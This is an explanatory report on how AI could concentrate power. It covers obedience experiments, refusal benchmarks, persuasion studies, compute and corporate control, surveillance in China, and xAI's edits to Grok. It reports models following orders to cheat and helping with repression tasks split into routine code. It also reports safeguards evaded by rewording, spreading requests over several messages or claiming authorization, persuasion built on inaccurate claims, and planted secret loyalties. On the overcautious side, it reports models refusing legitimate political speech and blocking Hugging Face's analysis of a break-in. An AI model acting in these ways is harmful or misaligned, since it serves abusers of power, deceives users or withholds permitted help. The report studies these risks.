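Researchers can test whether AI carries out orders that people refuse and whether a chatbot moves opinion towards the side its operator favours, though they can't run an experiment on whether a president would order a coup. A controller with obedient AI would need fewer soldiers and officials, and one whose chatbot could change minds would face less opposition from the public.

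### Cheating for small sums

The clearest comparison of human and machine obedience involves less than a dollar per person. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed participants ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who claimed ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had to set up a simple program to do it for them:

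| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Typed in the numbers | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose examples for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could set a goal without spelling out the lie. A head of state could similarly tell an AI system to reduce opposition in the capital and not ask how.

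In the next experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4 carried them out. The 975 human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the instructor wanted. Nearly all agents of both kinds followed honest instructions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that when the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, people obeyed 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79%.

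In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35% tax on it would go to the Red Cross. Human agents followed 26% of the instructions to declare nothing, while GPT-4 followed 61%.

If a scheme needed five human agents who each independently obeyed 42% of the time, all five would obey about 1% of the time. Five copies of GPT-4 given the same instruction would mostly do the same thing, so the chance that all five obeyed would stay close to 93%.

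We can't predict from these percentages what a battalion would do. An anonymous online worker who refuses to cheat loses a few cents, whereas a soldier who refuses an order may go to prison, and one who joins a failed coup may be executed. The soldier has also sworn an oath and watches what his comrades do. Those pressures could make people more or less obedient than they were in the experiment. The tax results suggest that both people and models comply less when the harm is more obvious, though the two tasks differed in other ways. GPT-4 was still more than twice as likely as a person to obey.

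The models are also old. Köbis and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and companies have since trained their models to refuse more kinds of request. The team's general reminder that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity" worked on GPT-4, but the three newer models still mostly cheated on the die rolls. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best on all four models. That placement is a weakness in a safeguard against abuse, because the user who writes the instructions is the person it has to restrain.

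### Which models refuse to help with repression

Newer tests use requests that are much closer to the abuses people fear. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall tested five models on 138 scenarios in March 2026. He asked for help with tasks such as building a surveillance system, spreading disinformation and using customer data to find a company's critics. Other AI models graded the answers.

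Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. The models generally resisted less when Hall used milder words or spread the request over several messages, although Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted every multi-message request.

All five models failed when the request looked like routine programming. Hall gave them code that plainly served an authoritarian purpose and asked for a small improvement. GPT-5.4 fixed a fault in a database of citizens' "social credit" scores without questioning the database's purpose. Opus 4.6 added record-keeping to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics. Opus 4.6 did refuse to improve code for identifying and disrupting dissidents, but such refusals were very rare.

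This is the most worrying result for the theory of AI-enabled coups, because a ruler's staff could divide almost any project into dull technical jobs. But Hall didn't give the same jobs to human programmers. Many of them might also have fixed the fault and done nothing more, so the test doesn't show that AI is more obedient than the people it would replace.

Hall has since extended the test. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* copied the scores of 20 models from its leaderboard on 20 July 2026. By then it had 103 scenarios that Hall had kept private, at nine levels of difficulty. These are some of the results:

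| Model | Developer | Requests resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 91.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 85.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 53.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | Zhipu | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 11.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% |

The article has at least one mistake. It counts Llama 4 Maverick among the 18 of 20 models that refused every direct request, which can't be true if that model resisted nothing. The overall scores still fit Hall's earlier findings and show how much depends on the developer's choices. The score for xAI's Grok rose from 25.2% in version 4.20 to 66% in version 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are about equally good at fixing software, yet Gemini resisted more than four times as many requests.

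A ruler who can't get help from Claude can therefore use another capable model. Refusals by the best models protect the public only to the extent that other available models are less capable.

*The Alignment Tax* argues that models with high scores are refusing useful work as well as harmful work. Hall's scenarios are all authoritarian, so high scores on them can't show that models also refuse useful work. The article has better evidence from the aftermath of the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the material because it looked like hacking, so its staff ran GLM 5.2 on their own machines instead.

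Hall reported in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic now uses his test to train its models as well as to evaluate them. That probably makes Claude safer, but it also makes Claude's scores harder to interpret, since a model can learn to recognise a style of question. Newer models aren't always more resistant to misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the model cooperates with misuse, and accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify, somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Someone plotting inside a government could make many plausible claims of authorization.

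### Requests that are only slightly suspicious

People can often take power without doing anything illegal. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 576 requests for help with gaining or removing power, none of which mentioned unlawful or harmful methods. In some requests, the user wanted to gain something, such as a licence. In others, the user wanted a competitor to lose a licence or wanted to take the competitor's licence.

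The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power, 14.5% of requests to remove someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to do both by taking power from someone else. The last figure is six percentage points higher than the sum of the other two, which suggests that models react to the combination and not only to its parts. They refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a society.

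Most attempts to take power from a society therefore got some help. These can include legitimate attempts, such as a political party trying to win an election, which a good assistant should help with. Martorell and colleagues counted partial help as compliance, switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and sent each request only once. In a preliminary check on eight models, switching reasoning on made refusals less common.

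When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for every type of power-shifting request. This could slow a government in which a leader's AI passes orders to other AI systems, unless the leader's AI claims to be human.

Persistence also raises the chance of getting a model's help. In its *Election safeguards update*, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of simulated influence operations, which are attempts to manipulate opinion with fake people or invented content. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of succeeding, ten attempts would have about a 46% chance of at least one success. Anthropic also monitors use of the model, which should stop some attempts. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026) tested 17 models on material from real operations by authoritarian states and found that most would help at least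 some of the time.

### Refusals that protect the ruler

A refusal can also help a government control its people. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country involved. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse requests about China than requests about a foreign or fictional place. They also refused more often when a request would help people organise, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. Research on Chinese censorship has similarly found that officials tolerate some criticism but suppress attempts to mobilise people.

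Liu and colleagues can't tell whether regulation caused this, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and design. The problem also extends to models that no government has told what to refuse. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) asked models for flyers and poems criticising governments. The models refused 34% of the requests about repressive states, where critics most need the help, and 14% of those about freer ones.

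*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) describes a related failure in which models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. A high refusal rate is therefore a safeguard only if the model refuses the people abusing power. After a coup, a model trained simply to respect the rules could end up enforcing the plotters' decrees.

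### The controller's own version

All these tests treat the person making the request as a customer, who has to accept the model as it is, rather than as someone who controls it and can change it. Anthropic's system card mentions that a "helpful-only" version of the model, without any safeguards, exists during training. Companies have a good reason to make such versions, since they need to know what a model could do if somebody got past its safeguards. But this means a company can already have a version of its best model without the refusals that outsiders meet.

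Hall acknowledges that no test of a public model could detect a company head who changed the model to suit himself. He thinks the chief executive of a leading laboratory, or a powerful official, will "always" be able to get around a model's guardrails. That claim may be too strong where other staff have to agree to the change.

A controller could also hide the change from later users by giving the model a secret loyalty. Researchers have sometimes found hidden aims that others planted in a model as a test, but nobody can reliably show that a model has none.

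### One conversation about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on whether AI can change political opinions. The team recruited 76,977 people in Britain and used 19 language models to argue about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale after talking to a model, and the team compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

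The most persuasive set-up moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. When the team recontacted some participants a month after they talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. These are relative gains, so a model that moved people by eight points might move them by twelve after the training. Beckwith notes in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots* that using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. This weakens the fear that a company could use what it knows about its customers to find the perfect argument for each of them.

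The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. A controller who is willing to lie therefore has an advantage over an honest opponent, at least until someone checks the claims.

That advantage isn't exclusive to the leading companies. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that developers can train very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. An opposition party could afford such a model, but it would help only if people were free to use it.

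Opinions about candidates seem harder to change than opinions about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 participants before the 2024 US election. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Changing survey answers is different from changing behaviour, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour too.

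### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In those experiments, people agreed to discuss politics and paid attention. Someone who secretly controlled a popular assistant would have to influence people who had opened it to plan a holiday or write an email. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an AI assistant spent eight weeks trying to change its users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. The researchers chose this subject partly because an assistant would have many chances to bring it up.

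The hidden eight-week campaign had little effect. In a separate experiment with 1,406 people, a single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale, which was ten times the campaign's effect.

Even a small effect could matter in a close vote. Suppose opinion follows a bell curve, voters are evenly split, and everyone's opinion shifts in the same direction by 0.036 standard deviations, a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. About 1.4% of voters would change sides, making the result 51.4% to 48.6%. But this assumes that every voter uses the same assistant, that a view about basic income translates directly into a vote, and that nobody argues for the other side.

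Neither kind of experiment tested people who depend on a single AI for information. Participants still had newspapers, friends and rival chatbots, and eight weeks is short compared with a childhood spent learning from one AI tutor. A government that controlled the assistant and blocked the alternatives might be much more persuasive than the field experiment suggests. It also might not need to persuade anybody if it could use AI to stop its opponents from finding one another. For a company that has only a popular chatbot, hidden persuasion looks like a slow and unreliable way to gain power, and it would leave evidence in millions of conversations.

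## How concentrated control of leading AI is now

A chatbot with a hidden agenda, or a workforce of obedient agents, gives its owner much less power if many other people have equally good ones. How few organisations have the best AI depends on whether one counts chipmakers, data centre owners or model developers, which are often different companies.

### From chips to customers

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China, for designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Google. Chip purchases are also concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five biggest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

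Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25%, equivalent to five million of Nvidia's H100 processors. Most of that computing power comes from chips Google designed itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rent abroad.

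Economists often summarise shares like these with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight, so a market in which one firm has 50% and fifty others have 1% each scores 2,550. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat markets that score above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and American regulators consider those between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated.

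Epoch puts Meta's share of computing power at about 10%, which leaves 36% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. Google has more than any of them, and Epoch AI names Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as the four largest owners, so Oracle has less than Meta. If Oracle still has at least 5%, and nobody outside the five has more than that, the index must lie between these totals:

| Owner | Most even split | Least even split |
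|---|---|---|
| Google | 25² = 625 | 25² = 625 |
| Meta | 10² = 100 | 10² = 100 |
| Microsoft | 13² = 169 | 25² = 625 |
| Amazon | 13² = 169 | 6² = 36 |
| Oracle | 10² = 100 | 5² = 25 |
| Everyone else (29%) | Close to 0 | 141 |
| HHI | About 1,160 | About 1,550 |

Ownership of AI computing is therefore moderately concentrated, about as much as a market with six to nine equal firms.

But the companies that own the machines often aren't the ones using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented computers under their owner, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025 at 10% to 15%. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the total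 between them. Much of the rest went to tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

By Epoch's rough estimates, those five add only about 340 points to a concentration index for all AI computing. An index for the five alone comes to about 2,300, which is highly concentrated. The lower figure better indicates how many organisations could run a large number of AI agents, and the higher figure better indicates how many could train the next leading model.

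The leaders' share of the world's computing power may also grow quickly. Epoch calculates that two companies starting with 20% would have about 80% within five years if they quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled. Epoch calls the calculation naive, and such growth would need enormous investment, but OpenAI's computing power did grow that fast in 2024 and 2025.

Companies rarely publish what it costs to train each model, so their total spending better shows how much it costs to compete. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that the company has also committed to $417 billion of future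 leases.

Few countries have investors willing to fund leading AI. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times as much as in China. This comparison overstates the gap in total investment because the Chinese government also invests through its own funds.

Leading AI companies can lose customers more easily than data centres. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% from the previous quarter, yet Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) considers this a poor quarter by the company's standards. Users had disliked several Claude models, and OpenAI's Astra had impressed them. Open-weight models are also heavily used. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) report that Fireworks, a company that hosts such models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens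 (fragments of text) a day by August. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers in late March, though the comparison leaves out ChatGPT.

### Who decides inside the companies

Market shares can't show whether a few individuals control AI, and voting rights and board seats are better evidence. For example, a town's only water company can have thousands of shareholders and a strict regulator, while each of ten competing newspapers may print whatever its owner wants.

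Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the share has no claim on profits and that issuing new stock can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. If four founders agree, they can outvote all other shareholders. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, hold stock that normally has no vote.

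However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The founders' share carries the right to elect the other three. Four of the trust's five seats are filled, and its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust's founding agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check how the trust might be dissolved. Mowshowitz concludes from the share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

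It's less clear who could stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that he had seen no explicit rule requiring a decision to release a model to go to the board. He also called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

OpenAI's rules are clearer on this point. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company but appoints and removes all its directors. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board, which gives him some independence, but many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the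 board of the company they are supposed to supervise.

Formal control of both companies therefore rests with small groups, which at Anthropic means seven founders and four trustees. That control is far more concentrated than the market for AI, though no one person holds it. The power to elect directors also doesn't by itself let someone secretly retrain a model. A founder who wanted to do that would still need engineers to help or to ignore it.

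OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but it couldn't keep him out. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The employees had power because the company couldn't function without them. If AI did most of their work, a threat to resign would carry less weight, whether they supported the chief executive or opposed him.

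### Whether competitors will keep up

Many people doubt that a lead of only a few months would let anyone dominate, and recent scores support them. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index of AI capability, close behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Lynch puts the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one at just 2.7% in March.

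Open-weight models are not far behind either. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long they take to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gives a similar figure. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matches the scores closed models had half a year earlier.

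A developer can catch up through distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. This is cheaper than discovering good answers by trial and error. In January 2025, DeepSeek published six small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by its larger model R1. A competitor can do the same with another developer's model if it can buy enough access without being noticed.

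Competitors can narrow a leader's advantage by training their own models on the leading model's answers, a practice called distillation, but only while the leader sells access to that model. If a company kept its best system for its own use, competitors would lose this source of training data when they most needed it. It is therefore risky to assume that today's gap of three or four months would stay that small during a period of secrecy, especially since outsiders don't know how much of the catching up depends on distillation.

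The published gaps also compare only models that are on sale. Laboratories hold others, such as OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and in spring 2026 Anthropic gave only its staff and selected outside organisations access to a preview of Mythos. If a company's internal model is four months ahead of its public one, an open-weight model 93 days behind the public model is about seven months behind the internal one. If time horizons also double every 3.6 months, the latest rate for METR's tasks, the company's advantage is about 3.9-fold, compared with 1.8-fold when calculated from its public model.

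Outsiders would struggle to check this. Lynch reports that AI companies' average score on a disclosure index fell from 58 to 40 points in a year, and that they often disclose the least about their most capable models.

Two organisations with equally good models can still differ greatly in how many copies they can run. OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 processors at the end of 2025. A government agency with 10,000 could download an equally capable model and still run only one copy for every 170 of OpenAI's. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents that could soon be running worldwide, if they all used cheap models. A company with a tenth of the necessary computers could run almost 200 million. The capacity to run agents is growing faster than raw computing power, because newer chips are better suited to running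 them. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, raw computing power grew only 2.6 times in that year.

Automated AI research could also widen a small lead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that its central plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its competitors if it fails at this. Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend predicted, as one would expect if AI had begun to speed up its own development. But Epoch rightly treats the score as a single data point.

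Competition is therefore a good reason to think no company dominates today, but a weaker reason to expect the same in 2032. It will continue only if companies keep selling their best models and several of them can still afford the computers.

### Access for many or for few

Giving more people the technology would make control less concentrated, but some of them would use it to do harm. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It studied fixes that the developers had published but that hadn't yet reached users, and worked out how to exploit the flaws. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. It couldn't break into Google's Chrome, though Epoch thinks a stronger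 model or better instructions might succeed.

A company can withdraw a closed model or block a suspicious customer, but no one can recall an open-weight model after people have copied it. This also means that neither its developer nor a government can take it away from a dissident or a small country. Keeping several closed developers at the same level would avoid some of the danger of open release, but Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves each developer less time to make its systems safe.

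Anthropic let companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase use a preview of Mythos to find and repair software weaknesses before attackers had anything comparable. This probably made important software safer, but it also left a private company to decide whose computers mattered enough to protect, with no public rules for the choice.

In August 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears* (Wheatley, 2026) reported Altman's concern that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI while everyone else lost their say. Altman thought the fear of AI escaping human control could itself lead to this, because frightened people might "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley took this as a dig at Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants more government regulation.

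Three weeks later, Altman said AI could go very badly if people lost control of it or if enormous power became concentrated in one person, company or country (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). He said the results could be "extremely dystopian" if a person or company used a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, and that avoiding both dangers would require a "narrow middle path".

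Critics find it hard to accept such warnings from the people building the systems. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, argues that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices give this criticism some support. OpenAI uses more than a tenth of the world's AI computing power and has at least tripled its computing power every year. It keeps its most powerful models closed, although it released two smaller open-weight models in 2025. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and in July it declined to endorse such models.

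Every side of this argument also has a commercial interest in it. Closed models protect the income of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia, which argues for open models, sells chips to whoever runs them. Altman's warning could still be correct, and a company that withdrew from the race might leave fewer competitors. But OpenAI could reduce the concentration of power inside the company without waiting for a law. For instance, it could require the safety committee's consent before each major release, instead of letting the chief executive decide unless the committee steps in.

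## What those in control have done, and what restrained them

Governments and company owners have had AI below human level for years, and how they have used it is some guide to what they would do with better systems. The most careful study concerns the Chinese police.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then prevents unrest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They matched these by quarter and prefecture (an administrative area below the province) with about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

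Police did buy more software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. But a booming city might have both more protests and more money for software. To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues also looked only at unrest that the weather helped cause. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather in the street, but it presumably gives the police no other reason to buy software. This method found a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

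It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. The study therefore tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more of the technology:

unrest = a × W + b × (W × S) + other terms

Here W is how favourable the weather is to unrest, and S is the stock of facial recognition that the police had bought by the previous quarter. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average. The estimates were about 0.92 for a and −0.23 for b. One extra unit of W therefore raises unrest by about 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock, and by about 0.69, a quarter less, in one whose stock is one standard deviation above average.

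That estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The effect was larger where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, and cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no significant effect either, which makes it less likely that better-run local government alone explains the result. Still, nobody assigned the systems at random, and police who bought them may have adopted other methods at the same time.

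A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This bears directly on the theory that AI could replace the people a ruler depends on, because it is a recorded case of a state using AI to get more control from fewer new staff. But AI was far from replacing the police entirely, since officers still had to make the arrests.

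The police purchases also improved the technology. Within two years of its first contract from a police force that had recently faced unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Much of the new software was for ordinary commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues call this a mutually reinforcing relationship, though they don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

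*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer study presented in August 2026, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cameras reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests seem to have moved a few streets away. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests overall, especially where cameras were dense. The study suggests that cameras make people careful about where they stand, while facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows. The city-level result is an association, so it doesn't prove this explanation.

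Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) object in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that recorded dissent in China has kept rising despite this surveillance. In 2022, protests against pandemic lockdowns spread across the country and ended in open criticism of the central leadership. But protests can increase even if surveillance prevents some of them. If worsening grievances alone would have raised the number of protests by 40%, and surveillance prevented a fifth of all protests, the number would still have risen by 12%. Rising dissent is good evidence that today's AI doesn't give a government total control, but it doesn't show that the technology has no effect.

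Carrozza and colleagues are more worried about governments that are only starting to become authoritarian. China spent decades building networks of neighbourhood committees and informers, and other states can now buy part of that capacity ready-made. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) uses a database of 1,636 international deals, in which China is the largest exporter, with 250, followed by the United States, with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, though they didn't import more of other advanced technologies from China in those years. Mature democracies were no more likely to buy from China in years of unrest.

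Mature democracies made more deals per country overall, 18 compared with about 9, so buying the technology is not in itself a sign of repression. The purchases by weaker democracies coincided with a decline in their political institutions but may not have caused it, because a government that had already decided to crack down might weaken the courts and buy the cameras in the same year.

Using facial recognition to stop protests is abuse by democratic standards, and residents of a Chinese prefecture can't object through an independent court or a competitive election. But some of the same systems help to catch thieves, and the contracts don't show how often the police used them for each purpose.

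### Grok and its owner

One company owner, Elon Musk, controls the Grok chatbot. His company xAI makes it and runs it on his social network, X. Most of the changes that drew criticism in 2025 were to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. A company can change these in minutes without retraining the model.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts two early episodes. In February, a new instruction briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and reversed the change. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject on which Musk often posts, in reply to unrelated questions such as one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said that somebody, whom it didn't name, had made an unauthorized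 change and bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

That summer, Musk was openly involved. In June he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it answered that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, and promised a fix. On another occasion, when Grok answered that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns.

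The New York Times measured the overall shift by asking Grok 41 political questions under each of xAI's successive prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that, by 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. In May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but by July it named the left, after xAI told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

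Musk's control was far from complete. Answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues, moved to the left (FlowingData, 2025). In early July, Grok also praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the new prompt wording. Musk said he was aiming for political neutrality, and Fortune (2025) reported at the time that it was unclear whether he was personally driving the changes. But xAI's version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, so the slant came mainly from choices made in the prompt rather than from the underlying model.

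After the release of Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own on a controversial subject. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt, when he asked Grok whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

Willison (2025), in *Grok*, thought the model's searches for Musk's views were probably unintended. The system prompt that Grok readily output contained no instruction to look them up. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, he got a long comparison of both sides. His best guess was that Grok had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so looked up Musk's view when someone asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It added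 an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

If that explanation is right, a model can come to defer to its owner without anyone asking it to. This is much weaker than a secret loyalty, because Grok's searches were visible and the company corrected the behavior within a week. But it suggests that a test could detect deference to a company head without showing whether anyone planned it.

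Most of what xAI did was lawful editorial control, the kind newspaper owners have always had. The better complaint is that the company was dishonest, because it advertised neutrality while adjusting answers its owner disliked. Users could object by switching to another chatbot, and reporters could test each version because they had the prompts. Reporters would have found it much harder to reconstruct a change made through training. Inside the company, the review rule may restrain an employee who acts alone, but Musk can change the rule.

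### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit what the US government could do with its model, Claude. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

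Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a court opinion:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gives him until 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
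| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a significant supply-chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

Besides ending a contract, the label bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. This was potentially a much greater threat to Anthropic than losing $200 million, about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

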